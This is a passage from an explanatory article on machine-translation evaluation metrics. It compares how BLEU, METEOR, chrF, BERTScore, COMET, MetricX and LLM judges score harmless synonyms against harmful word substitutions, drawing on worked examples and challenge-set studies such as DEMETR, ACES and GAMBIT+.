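A sentence-level BLEU score therefore means little unless the reader knows which smoothing method was used. All seven methods use only match counts and sentence lengths, so they too give "doctor" and "lawyer" the same score when neither word is in the reference.

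Smoothing brought BLEU somewhat closer to human judges. Chen and Cherry took pairs of translations of the same sentence from WMT's 2012 and 2013 evaluations, leaving out pairs that the judges had rated equal. Their correlations imply that, for translation into English, BLEU without smoothing agreed with the judge on about 58% of pairs, counting a tie as half right. The best smoothing method reached about 62%, while chance would give 50%. For translation out of English, the figures were about 56% and 59%. The systems all predate the shift to neural translation, so the exact percentages may not hold today. When Chen and Cherry averaged the sentence scores to rank whole systems, the choice of smoothing method made almost no difference.

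### When the deductions cancel

A defender of BLEU can reply that the deductions for harmless synonyms don't matter, because they may cancel out between systems over a whole test set.

Suppose two systems differ from the reference only in single words. In every 100 words, system A makes 2 harmful and 10 harmless substitutions, while system B makes 6 harmful and 3 harmless ones. A is clearly better. If every harmful substitution is a major error under MQM, A loses 10 points per 100 words and B loses 30. But B has the higher overlap with the reference, because it matches 91 of every 100 words and A matches only 88.

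Suppose the substitutions fall at random in a long text. If a share *q* of the words is replaced, a run of *n* words is intact with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. BLEU's four precisions are then about (1 − *q*), (1 − *q*)², (1 − *q*)³ and (1 − *q*)⁴, and their geometric mean is (1 − *q*)^2.5. When *q* is small, each substitution per 100 words lowers BLEU by about 2.5 points.

| System | Harmful per 100 words | Harmless per 100 words | Matching words | Approximate BLEU |
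|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 88 | 72.6 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 91 | 79.0 |
| B, if it used as many synonyms as A | 6 | 10 | 84 | 64.7 |

If B used as many synonyms as A, it would score about 8 points lower than A. In general, the system with fewer harmful substitutions scores higher only if it makes fewer extra harmless substitutions than the number of harmful ones it avoids. A makes 7 more harmless substitutions than B and avoids only 4 harmful ones. If A made 5 harmless substitutions instead of 10, it would make only 2 more than B and would score higher.

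Systems that learned from similar data by similar methods probably use synonyms about equally often. A translation network trained on text like the test set may not use them as often as a large language model that paraphrases freely. Callison-Burch and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2006, partly because of a study in which human judges assessed real systems. They thought BLEU appropriate for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems with similar strategies. They advised against using it to compare radically different systems or to look for improvements that are rare in the test text. Rare improvements are hard to detect because, by the approximation above, correcting one wrong name in every thousand words raises BLEU by at most a quarter of a point.

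One reason to keep using BLEU is that it allows comparison with earlier work. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) lists insensitivity to synonyms among BLEU's known limitations, but keeps it as the main automatic metric because related work on Semitic languages reports it. Bilingual native speakers also rate adequacy and fluency in the evaluation, on separate five-point scales.

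A larger test set doesn't help when the deductions don't cancel. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of BLEU's error would remain however much data was used. They simulated repeated evaluations by resampling data from 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019. BLEU ranked the two systems differently from the human ratings in 14.1% of pairs. They estimated that it would still rank 12.7% of pairs wrongly with unlimited test text and unlimited human ratings.

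So BLEU got about seven in eight pairs right. Either the deductions mostly cancelled out, or many of the systems were so far apart in quality that the deductions didn't matter. The 12.7% it got wrong includes bias of every kind, and nobody knows how much of it came from synonyms. The raters, some of them crowdworkers, were asked how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference, not the source, so they may have penalised some of the same harmless departures from the reference that BLEU did.

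Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, tested more directly whether a metric treats all systems alike. They argue that the same score should correspond to the same human rating, whichever system wrote the translation. The scores in the invented example don't meet this standard. B could keep its 3 harmless substitutions, make 9 harmful ones and still get A's score of 72.6, although A makes only 2 harmful ones.

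For each metric, von Däniken and colleagues fitted a single curve for all systems that converts metric scores into expected MQM ratings. They then measured how much this curve overrates or underrates each system, and calculated the gap between the most overrated and the most underrated system.

| WMT 2023 data, in MQM points | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 9.02 | 2.06 | 4.23 |
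| Best metric for that language pair | 2.11 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| BLEU, random halves of one system's output | 2.20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Nine MQM points are almost two major errors per segment. As a check for chance, the last row gives the largest distances that appear when random halves of a single system's output are treated as different systems. These are far smaller than BLEU's distances between real systems.

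But these figures are weaker evidence of favouritism than they look. A metric that gave every translation the same score would favour no system's vocabulary, yet it would overrate all the bad systems and underrate all the good ones. Based on the human averages that von Däniken and colleagues report, this constant metric's distances would be 10.50, 2.46 and 4.47, not much larger than BLEU's. Most of BLEU's distance could therefore come from its scores being a poor guide to the quality of single segments, and we can't tell from the data how much comes from that and how much from a preference for systems that happen to choose the reference translator's words.

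## Metrics that credit related words: METEOR, word vectors and trained models

BLEU gives "doctor" and "lawyer" the same score when the reference has "physician", because it only checks whether words are identical. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) also checks whether two different words are synonyms or forms of one word. Later metrics replace METEOR's list of synonyms with word vectors or with models trained on human ratings.

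### How METEOR scores a sentence

METEOR starts by pairing words of the output with words of the reference. A word can belong to at most one pair. The 2005 version looks for pairs in three stages, and each stage considers only the words that earlier stages left over:

1. Exact: the two words are identical.
2. Stem: they are identical once a program has stripped their endings, so "computers" pairs with "computer".
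3. Synonym: they share an entry in WordNet.

WordNet, a database of English from Princeton University, groups words into synsets, sets of words that can express the same concept. Open English Wordnet, a successor to WordNet, puts "physician" in a synset with "doctor", "doc", "MD", "Dr." and "medico".

Precision, *P*, is the share of output words that have a partner, and recall, *R*, is the share of reference words that have one. METEOR combines them in a mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

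*F* = 10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*)

Word order enters through chunks. A chunk is a run of paired words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both sentences. The more chunks there are for a given number of pairs, the more the score falls:

METEOR = *F* × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / pairs)³)

The reference is again "The committee asked the old physician to resign last week". If the output has "doctor" instead of "physician", nine words match exactly and the tenth matches through WordNet. *P*, *R* and *F* are all 1, and the whole sentence is one chunk, so the score is 1 − 0.5 × (1/10)³ = 0.9995, the same as for an exact copy of the reference.

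If the output has "lawyer", METEOR pairs only nine words. "Physician" has one sense in HyperDic's *English > physician*, an online listing of WordNet, and "lawyer" is not among its synonyms. *P*, *R* and *F* are each 0.9, and the unpaired word splits the paired words into two chunks, so the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × (2/9)³), or about 0.895. METEOR therefore scores the harmless substitution above the harmful one, which BLEU can't do.

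METEOR also compares the output with each reference separately and keeps the best score, whereas BLEU pools the references.

### Where WordNet gets it wrong

The next table applies the 2005 formula to more changes to the same sentence. Suppose a bilingual reader has checked each change against the source, where the man is old in years.

| Change | Meaning | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" for "physician" | kept | 65.8 | 0.9995 |
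| "panel", "doctor" and "quit" together | kept | 0 | 0.895 |
| "elderly" for "old" | kept | 65.8 | 0.895 |
| "step down" for "resign" | kept | 63.2 | 0.886 |
| "lawyer" for "physician" | changed | 65.8 | 0.895 |
| "month" for "week" | changed | 88.0 | 0.899 |
| "former" for "old" | changed | 65.8 | 0.9995 |
| "submit" for "resign" | changed | 70.7 | 0.9995 |
| "not" inserted before "to resign" | changed | 70.2 | 0.986 |
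| "committee" and "physician" swapped | changed | 41.5 | 0.938 |

METEOR scores the sentence with "doctor" well above the one with "month", while BLEU wrongly ranks them in the opposite order. The sentence with three harmless substitutions scores 0.895 with METEOR, up from 0 with BLEU. But that is only as high as the score for the sentence with "lawyer", because Open English Wordnet doesn't list "panel" as a synonym of "committee".

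Open English Wordnet groups "elderly" with "aged", "older" and "senior" but treats "old" as a broader term, so METEOR doesn't match the two and deducts as much for "elderly physician" as for "old lawyer". Open English Wordnet does list "step down" as a synonym of "resign", but the 2005 version of METEOR pairs only single words. It finds no match for "step" or "down", and the sentence scores below the one about the lawyer.

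The opposite error comes from words with several senses. Banerjee and Lavie pair two words if any sense of one shares a synset with any sense of the other, and they call this "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". There are nine senses of "old" in HyperDic's *old*, and one of them is "belonging to some prior time". In that sense "old" is a synonym of "former", as onlineordbog.dk's *English dictionary*, which uses WordNet 3.0, also shows. METEOR therefore gives full credit to "the former physician", who has left the profession and may be forty. "Submit" gets full credit because people can resign themselves to their fate. (METEOR has used different editions of WordNet over the years, so a few entries may differ.)

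The academic title in the German sentence "Sie ist Doktor der Philosophie" causes the same problem. "Doctor" has a second synset for people with a PhD, but METEOR doesn't check which sense the reference uses. If the reference has "doctor" and the output has "physician", METEOR doesn't lower the output's score.

Apidianaki and Marie (2015), in *METEOR-WSD*, found an error of this type in real output: METEOR had matched "sound" with "voice". They used a program to pick the likely sense of each reference word and let METEOR use only the synonyms for that sense. This removed the bad match. But in another sentence the program chose the "transport" sense of "carrying", which blocked a correct synonym match with "conducting". METEOR recovered the match only because it also had a table of paraphrases. Overall, agreement with human judges hardly changed.

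WordNet has one synset for each concept, so even a correct synonym match can miss finer differences between near-synonyms. "Doc" and "medico" get the same 0.9995 as "doctor", although "The committee asked the old doc to resign" sounds odd in a formal report. "Commission" gets full credit for "committee", which is fine for many groups but wrong in a text about an organisation that has both.

The last two rows of the table don't involve synonyms. Inserting "not" adds one unmatched word, which lowers precision, but METEOR gives precision very little weight. If the reference had contained "not" and the system had left it out, recall would fall instead and the score would be 0.914. METEOR therefore deducts about six times as much for dropping a negation as for adding one, though both errors reverse the request.

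### Partial credit and paraphrases

Banerjee and Lavie suspected that full credit for every kind of match was too generous, and suggested that "computer" might one day match "computers" with a credit of 0.8 and "workstation" with 0.3. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version in which an English word earns 1 for an exact match, 0.8 for a WordNet synonym and 0.6 for a shared stem. The developers chose these weights, and most of the formula's other numbers, by searching for the values whose scores agreed best with human rankings of translations.

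The newer version also separates content words from function words such as "the" and "to", and gives a content word three times the weight in English. Suppose that the physician sentence has seven content words and three function words. Its total weight is then 7 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 6. Before the deduction for word order, the scores are:

- "doctor" for "physician": (6 − 0.75 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.975
- "an" for "the": (6 − 0.25) / 6 = 0.958
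- "lawyer" for "physician": (6 − 0.75) / 6 = 0.875

BLEU gives all three changes the same score. METEOR improves on this by deducting only a little for the synonym and much less for an article than for a wrong profession.

A fourth kind of match uses a paraphrase table, which can pair phrases of different lengths. A program builds the table from texts that exist in two languages. It takes an English phrase *e*₁, looks up every foreign phrase *f* that translates it, and then looks up every other English phrase *e*₂ that translates *f*:

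*P*(*e*₂ | *e*₁) = Σ *P*(*f* | *e*₁) × *P*(*e*₂ | *f*), summed over all *f*

"Physician" and "doctor" count as paraphrases because both translate *Arzt*. "Elderly" and "old", or "step down" and "resign", could be paired in the same way. The program discards pairs whose total probability is below 0.01, but some bad pairs remain. If "bank" translates as *Bank* 90% of the time and *Bank* translates as "bench" 5% of the time, the pair "bank" and "bench" has a probability of 0.045 and stays in the table. Apidianaki and Marie note that paraphrases from this method often mix different senses.

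An English paraphrase match scores 0.6. If the paraphrase table contains "elderly" for "old", the sentence's score rises from 0.875 to 0.95. The sentence with "former" still scores higher, at 0.975, because METEOR gives more credit for WordNet matches than for paraphrase matches.

The paraphrase table probably matters more in practice than WordNet. Denkowski's manual for the software, *Meteor 1.5*, includes a sample run on 61,600 words of English output. METEOR matched 37,110 of them exactly, 511 by stem, 939 through WordNet and 6,975 through the paraphrase table. The remaining 16,065 words, about a quarter, got no credit, but the run doesn't show how many of them were errors.

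### Languages without the resources

All of this works best in English. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) extended METEOR to Spanish, French and German but could not find a free WordNet for any of them. Denkowski's manual for version 1.5 still lists synonym matching only for English. Arabic, Czech, French, German and Spanish have paraphrase tables, and eleven more languages, from Danish to Turkish, have only stemming. For any other language, METEOR matches only identical words unless the user builds a paraphrase table. The 2014 version includes a script that builds one from the kind of bilingual text used to train a translation system.

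The same harmless substitution can therefore lower the score by different amounts in different languages. METEOR gives an English synonym in WordNet a credit of 0.8. A German synonym can match only through the paraphrase table, where the tuned credit is 0.2. An Italian synonym gets no credit, so METEOR counts it as a wrong word, just as BLEU does.

In *Word2Vec vs DBnary* (2016), Servan, Bérard and colleagues filled some of the gaps with synonyms from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary. They also tried word vectors, which need a large amount of text but no dictionary.

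### Shared letters

chrF needs no resources at all. The runs of characters it counts are normally one to six letters long, and it combines precision and recall with more weight on recall. Taken by itself, the word "resign" contains 21 such runs. If the system writes "resignation", as in "asked for the old physician's resignation", all 21 still match, and chrF rightly gives credit for a related form that BLEU would count as a miss. This is especially helpful in languages where a word has many endings.

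But "resist" shares 10 of the 21 runs, while "quit" shares only the letter "i", so chrF would score "asked the old physician to resist" above "asked the old physician to quit". Like BLEU, chrF does not use the source text.

### Word vectors with a threshold

Servan and colleagues replaced METEOR's stem and synonym stages with a comparison of word vectors. A program derives each word's vector of 50 numbers from the five words on either side of it in a large body of text. Their version of METEOR pairs two words if the cosine between their vectors is above 0.80.

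Matching words by their vectors finds synonyms that dictionaries leave out. It is also likely to match words that appear in similar contexts, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" or "rose" and "fell", which METEOR with WordNet would reject.

On French-to-English output from 2014, adding both the Wiktionary synonyms and the vectors raised the METEOR scores of five systems by 1.2 to 1.4 points and did not change their ranking. The scores rose because METEOR matched more pairs of words, but a wrong pair raises the score as much as a correct one, so the increase does not show that the added pairs were correct.

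### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) drops the threshold. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to compute a vector for each word or piece of a word. Unlike the vectors in Servan's METEOR, these depend on the sentence, so "doctor" has different vectors in "doctor of philosophy" and "the doctor examined the child". This should help with some of the wrong-sense matches.

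BERTScore then compares every word in the output with every word in the reference. Each output word is matched to the reference word with the highest cosine, and the average of these cosines is the precision. Recall does the same from the reference's side, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A replaced word contributes its cosine with its counterpart to the average. If "doctor" has a cosine of 0.95 with "physician", "lawyer" has one of 0.85, and the nine unchanged words in the physician sentence each have a cosine of 1 with their counterparts, the sentences score 0.995 and 0.985. The cosines of 1 are a simplification, because word vectors depend on context and the replacement shifts them slightly. The synonym correctly scores higher, but only by 0.01, compared with about 0.10 for METEOR. In a forty-word sentence, the gap would be 0.0025.

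Zhang and colleagues offer two adjustments. One subtracts the average score of unrelated sentences and stretches the rest of the scale. With an average of 0.85, the two scores become 0.967 and 0.900. This makes scores easier to read but can't change any ranking. The other adjustment gives rare words more weight, using the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word. In a test set of 1,000 sentences, a word found in half of them gets a weight of 0.69, and a word found in only one gets 6.91. Names are often rare, so this weighting should make a wrong name lower the score more.

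In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". A metric that uses the cosine similarity between word vectors can link "foreign" to "imported" and "people" to "consumers" without a dictionary.

BERTScore is weakened by the fact that BERT also learns from context. "Month" fits most of the gaps where "week" fits, so it may well have a higher cosine similarity to "week" than "panel" has to "committee". BERTScore would then rate the wrong date above the harmless synonym. BERTScore also doesn't take the source as input. If the reference has "forest" for a small *Wald* and the system uses the better word "woods", that choice can only lower the system's score.

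### COMET and MetricX

COMET and MetricX are trained metrics, models that learn to predict how people rate translations. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions closer to human ratings. Nobody specifies how much credit a synonym should get. If raters rarely deduct points for translating *Arzt* as "doctor", the model can learn not to deduct any either.

The standard version of COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. A small network takes the translation and reference vectors, along with the differences and products that compare the translation with each of the other two texts, and outputs one score. Because the source is an input, COMET can in principle give credit for "woods". But each vector has to represent a whole sentence. If it is an average over words, replacing one word in a sentence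 of forty changes it only slightly, and the network has to detect that small change.

MetricX processes the source, reference and translation together. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built the 2025 version from the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3. Their sample input has a Czech source, an English reference with "a draught from a grave" and a translation with "a draft from a grave". BLEU counts "draft" as a wrong word. MetricX also receives the label "English (United Kingdom)", so it has the information it would need to treat "draft" as a regional spelling.

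The first stage of training uses direct assessment scores, mostly from non-expert raters, and the second mixes these with expert MQM scores. Juraska and colleagues leave the source out of some examples in the first stage but keep it in every example in the second, because the MQM raters had worked from the source without a reference. The model can run with or without a reference. On three language pairs from 2024, removing the reference changed its sentence-level accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so it must get much of its information from the source.

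Trained metrics can still credit a wrong word that appears in similar contexts to the right one, because they start from language models whose vectors were learned from context. They are also fitted to human ratings, and since WMT's raters overlook many errors, the metrics will presumably miss those errors too. Juraska and colleagues add some artificial bad translations to the training data, including fluent text unrelated to the source, but the types they name don't include a good translation with one wrong word.

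Training data, like METEOR's dictionaries, also covers some languages better than others. Direct assessment scores exist for nearly 50 language pairs, but the public MQM data covers only seven. Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, so for most of them MetricX has to apply what it learned from ratings of other languages.

Anyone can look up why METEOR matched two words. COMET and MetricX have no word-matching step to inspect, so the only way to find out how replacing a word affects their scores is to score the sentence with the original word and again with the replacement.

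### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a translation or list its errors, given the source and sometimes a reference. When it lists errors, a replaced word lowers the score only if the judge marks it. Under the usual MQM weights, marking "lawyer" as a major error deducts 5 points, while leaving "doctor" unmarked deducts nothing. The deduction is the same regardless of sentence length, which is an advantage over averaging cosines, but the translation loses no points for "lawyer" if the judge misses it.

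GemSpanEval, the second model from Juraska and colleagues, lists errors like an LLM judge, but they trained it specifically for this task on MQM annotations. For each error, it quotes the wrong words and gives a type and a severity. If the quoted words occur more than once in the translation, it also quotes the surrounding words to identify the right occurrence. This is often necessary, since 21% of the errors that experts marked in one set of German translations consisted of text that occurred more than once.

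Because these models take the source as input, they could accept "woods", reject "former" and detect a mistake in the reference, but whether they do depends on what they have learned about the words. If a Greek drug name is very rare in a translation system's training data, the system may confuse it with another, and a scoring model trained on similar data could easily accept the error.

### What looser matching costs

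A metric that credits more harmless substitutions usually credits more harmful ones too. Suppose these words have the following cosine similarities to "physician", and a bilingual reader accepts "doctor" and "medic" but rejects the other two.

| Word | Meaning | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | kept | 0.92 |
| surgeon | changed | 0.86 |
| medic | kept | 0.78 |
| lawyer | changed | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.80, METEOR accepts "doctor" and "surgeon" but rejects "medic". Raising the threshold to 0.90 excludes "surgeon", while lowering it to 0.75 adds "medic" but still accepts "surgeon". No threshold accepts both of the right words and neither of the wrong ones. Servan and colleagues found that the threshold at which METEOR agreed best with human judges of English output ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, depending on the source language and METEOR's other resources.

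The effect on a comparison of systems depends on how many substitutions of each kind each system makes. In the invented example from earlier, system A makes 2 harmful and 10 harmless substitutions per 100 words, and system B makes 6 harmful and 3 harmless ones. For simplicity, the example deducts one point for every substitution that the metric rejects.

| Matching | Harmless accepted | Harmful accepted | Points A loses | Points B loses |
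|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0% | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Loose | 90% | 85% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

System A is better than system B, but exact matching scores B higher. Moderate matching ranks them correctly. Loose matching credits nearly all of A's synonyms, but it also credits most of B's errors, so B scores higher again.

If the metric accepts a share *a* of harmless substitutions and a share *b* of harmful ones, A scores higher when 7(1 − *a*) is less than 4(1 − *b*). The same holds for metrics with partial credit, such as BERTScore, if *a* and *b* are the average credit for each kind. The ranking of these two systems therefore depends on the ratio between the two rejection rates, not on how many synonyms the metric accepts. A metric that rejected every harmful substitution could still reject more than half of the harmless ones and rank A first.

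## Experiments that replace words on purpose

Researchers can estimate how many harmless and harmful substitutions a metric accepts by making the substitutions on purpose. They take a good translation, make one harmless change and one harmful change in separate copies, and check which copy the metric scores higher. For example, if the reference is "The doctor examined the child on Monday", a copy that replaces "doctor" with "physician" should score higher than one that replaces it with "dentist".

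The two versions differ in only one place, so any difference in score must come from that change. Comparing ordinary output from two systems rarely isolates the effect of a single change, because their translations of a sentence usually differ in several words.

The method's weakness is that researchers choose how often each change occurs. A challenge set with a thousand wrong names and a thousand synonyms doesn't show whether real systems get one name in fifty wrong or one in five thousand. In the invented comparison of systems A and B, such a set could show how a metric treats each kind of substitution, but not how many of each kind the two systems make.

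### One deliberate error per sentence

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, tested only the harmful changes in this design. They used Google Translate to translate 100 sentences of 15 to 25 words from each of ten languages, including German, Hindi and Japanese, into English. After correcting the worst translations, they made about 1,000 changed versions for each of 35 kinds of change, nearly all of them errors. For example, they changed "pain" to "pleasure", the talk show host Stephen Colbert to John Oliver, and the year a consulate opened from 1979 to 1997. Programs, including the language model GPT-3, suggested many of the changes, and people corrected them.

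A metric passes an item if it scores the unchanged translation higher than the changed one. A tie counts as a failure.

| Metric | Word too general | Word left untranslated | All critical errors | All minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 69.5% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| METEOR | 66.3% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 59.0% |
| chrF | 89.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| BERTScore | 93.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
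| COMET | 91.2% | 99.2% | 96.2% | 93.5% |

An example of a word that is too general is "activities" in place of "ceremonies". The critical errors include antonyms, wrong names, wrong numbers and added negations, but also missing nouns and verbs. Most of the minor errors are in spelling, punctuation or capitals, or are small grammatical errors, so METEOR's low figure for them matters little in judging how it scores word choice.

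BLEU's 69.5% mostly measures how often Google and the human translator chose the same word. When neither Google's word nor its replacement is in the reference, BLEU gives both versions of the translation the same score. This would happen, for example, if "committee" were replaced with "orchestra" and the reference had "commission".

chrF does much better, but not necessarily because it is better at detecting changes of meaning. Any new word alters the number of shared character runs, so chrF seldom ties. If it passed every item that BLEU passed and got half of the others right by luck, it would reach about 85%. Only the last five points need another explanation. On words that are too general, BERTScore and COMET are also only slightly ahead of chrF.

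The larger problem is that a metric could pass every item by lowering its score for every change. BLEU scores would have dropped just as often and by just as much if Karpinska and colleagues had replaced the same words with perfect synonyms that weren't in the reference. The pass rates therefore put a limit on how many harmful substitutions a metric misses, but they don't show whether it scores harmful substitutions lower than harmless ones.

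### How much a wrong number costs

A pass shows that the score fell, but it may have fallen very little. Karpinska and colleagues compared each drop with the drop for an empty translation:

*z* = (score of original − score of changed version) / (score of original − score of empty version)

If a metric gives the original 0.90, the changed version 0.86 and an empty string 0.10, *z* is 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. For BERTScore, the average *z* was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender. It was 0.33 when the whole sentence was in lower case, so BERTScore deducted more than seven times as much for missing capitals as for a wrong number.

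The other neural metrics were no better with numbers. Across all seven, the average was between 0.0038 and 0.07 for a wrong number, and between 0.086 and 0.72 for repeating the last word of a sentence four times. Karpinska and colleagues note that Amrhein and Sennrich also found COMET insensitive to wrong numbers and names in another 2022 study.

A version of COMET that works without a reference scored the right translation above an unrelated one only about half the time. In 88% of cases, it gave a higher score to the sentence without its final full stop.

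Small deductions are a problem because they add up in real translations, which differ from the reference in more than one word. A test with one change per sentence can't detect this. Suppose a wrong number lowers the score by 0.044 and each harmless synonym lowers it by 0.03. A sentence with two synonyms and the right number then scores below a sentence that matches the reference except for a wrong number.

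### A correct version that looks different

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built *ACES*, a challenge set in which the correct version often differs from the reference too. It has 36,476 items in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of difficulty. They generated some items automatically from existing multilingual test sets and wrote or corrected others by hand.

One item comes from a real mistake by a translation system. The German sentence describes a feathered animal with *Krallen* ("claws" in the reference) like the Velociraptor's, but the system produced "had crumbs like the Velociraptor". Amrhein and colleagues corrected this by hand in two ways, once with "claws" and once with "talons", and left the rest of the system's sentence unchanged.

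The system's sentence has 21 words and the reference 24, counting punctuation marks as words. If capitals don't matter, BLEU is:

| Word | Single words | Pairs | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claws | 13/21 | 9/20 | 6/19 | 3/18 | 30.2 |
| talons | 12/21 | 8/20 | 5/19 | 2/18 | 24.8 |
| crumbs | 12/21 | 8/20 | 5/19 | 2/18 | 24.8 |

BLEU scores the correct translation above the one with the wrong word, "crumbs", when the correct translation uses "claws", as the reference does, but not when it uses "talons". Whether BLEU appears to detect the error therefore depends on whether the correct translation copies the reference.

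chrF ties on "talons" and "crumbs" as well, by coincidence. Both words have six letters and end in "s". "Talons" gains an "l", an "o" and the "al" of "walked", while "crumbs" gains a "c", a "b" and the "mb" of "warm blooded", since chrF ignores spaces. METEOR would score "talons" higher only if WordNet or its paraphrase table linked the word to "claws".

BLEU does no better on several other items that Amrhein and colleagues use as illustrations:

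| Reference | Correct version | Wrong version | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | Nov. | August | tie |
| might end | could end | will end | tie |
| stock | vegetable stock | penny stock | tie |
| 100 feet | 30.5 metres | 100 metres | wrong version higher, with smoothing |

"August" is a sister term of "November" and would fit the sentence just as well. chrF should get this item right, because "Nov" shares several character sequences with "November". "Could" and "will" are both modal verbs, but the German source has *könnte*, which leaves open whether the event will happen. In the item with 100 feet, the wrong version copies the number without converting it, and BLEU gives credit for the match. Amrhein and colleagues admitted that unit conversion was beyond the metrics of 2022 and included it to encourage work on the problem.

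In the "stock" item, the reference is a question about what "stock" means, and the word could refer to soup or to shares. The German source has *Brühe*, so only the soup sense is right. Nothing in the reference favours "vegetable stock" over "penny stock", so only a metric that reads the German has the information to choose correctly.

### A wrong name in a familiar sentence

The items on names and numbers come in three levels of difficulty. In one item, the reference translation of a Spanish sentence is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The wrong versions replace "Madonna" with "Garza".

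| Level | Correct version | BLEU | Wrong version | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | 53.6 | the same wording, with Garza | 47.6 |
| 2 | as at level 1 | 53.6 | the reference's wording, with Garza | 80.0 |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | 0 | the reference's wording, with Garza | 80.0 |

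BLEU scores the correct version higher only at level 1, where the two versions are identical except for the name. At level 2, moving "however" and adding a comma lowers the score far more than naming the wrong singer does. (If the software ignored punctuation, the correct version would score slightly higher, 71.9 to 70.2.) At level 3, the correct version shares no three-word sequence with the reference. It scores only 9.2, even with smoothing that counts half a match for three-word sequences and a quarter of a match for four-word sequences.

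The levels also help explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. In 2021, WMT ran a level 1 test that changed a number in an otherwise identical translation, and most neural metrics performed well. Amrhein and colleagues thought this test was too easy because metrics in real use have to compare translations with different wording.

Level 3 resembles the comparison of systems A and B but is an extreme case, because Amrhein and colleagues deliberately chose paraphrases that looked very different from the reference.

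The trained metrics in WMT's 2022 evaluation also had the problem. After running them on the whole set, Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference. They also suggested combining metrics with different strengths. A year later, the team submitted the set to WMT's next round of metric tests, as *ACES* (2023) describes.

### What the newer sets test

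Both of these large sets date from October 2022, and Karpinska and colleagues used a version of COMET from 2021. More recent challenge sets mostly test other things. Lavie and colleagues describe four from WMT's 2025 evaluation, none of which compares a synonym with a wrong word.

GAMBIT+ comes closest, because it tests whether a harmless change affects metric scores. Its source texts, in English, Finnish or Turkish, mention people by occupation without giving their gender. The translations are in languages such as Arabic, Greek and Spanish, where a translator normally has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Each source text has one masculine and one feminine translation, and both should get the same score because nothing in the source favours either.

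Every metric in the analysis scored the two versions differently. Relative to each metric's own scale, the average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and about 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for several others. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but the feminine one higher for jobs like nursing and cleaning. These metrics gave lower scores for a harmless choice of word even though they don't compare translations with a reference.

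The source determines whether this change is harmless. *ACES* has an item in which a manager fires *die Bäckerin*, a female baker. The reference has only "the baker", but a translation that makes the baker male is still wrong.

CoDrift, another of the 2025 sets, contains translations that start correctly and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Trained metrics such as MetricX often scored these translations highly despite the wrong meaning. These errors span whole passages, though, and a metric trained to detect them could still fail to detect a single wrong word such as "dentist". A third set, MSLC25, includes a small trial with English spelling variants, which don't change the meaning. The fourth compares metrics with human ratings of ordinary translations for African languages.

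Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists several challenge-set papers for 2026. Judging by their titles, they cover gender bias across occupations, error correction, omissions and additions, and ways of combining scores, and none appears to be mainly about synonyms.

### Wrong words in Classical Chinese

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison. It tests overlap metrics, trained metrics and LLM judges on both harmful and harmless changes. The researchers had GPT-4o mini translate old Chinese texts and used translations by the nineteenth-century scholar James Legge as references.

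Three experts reviewed 150 passages translated by various language models and noted which errors would mislead a scholar. Simple rules or GPT-4o mini then inserted the same kinds of errors into other translations. In one, a line about telling male and female crows apart became a line about pigeons. In another, a duke became a king. The harmless changes mostly affected form, such as writing "Zhong Yong" as one word, adding the Chinese characters after a name, or dividing sentences differently with slight rephrasing.

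Quinjica and colleagues calculated how far the score fell for every pair. They converted each metric's drops to standard units to compare metrics with different scales. Higher numbers mean larger drops.

| Metric | Wrong word | Wrong title | Characters added | Name respaced | Sentences divided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.11 | +0.50 | −0.23 |
| chrF | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
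| COMET | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| MetricX-24 | +0.28 | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) | +0.87 | −0.19 | −0.73 | −0.56 | −0.74 |

The first two columns show errors, and the last three show harmless changes. The label "wrong word" is slightly misleading, because the instructions to GPT-4o mini also allowed wrong quantities and relationships, such as a king who ruled for three years instead of thirty.

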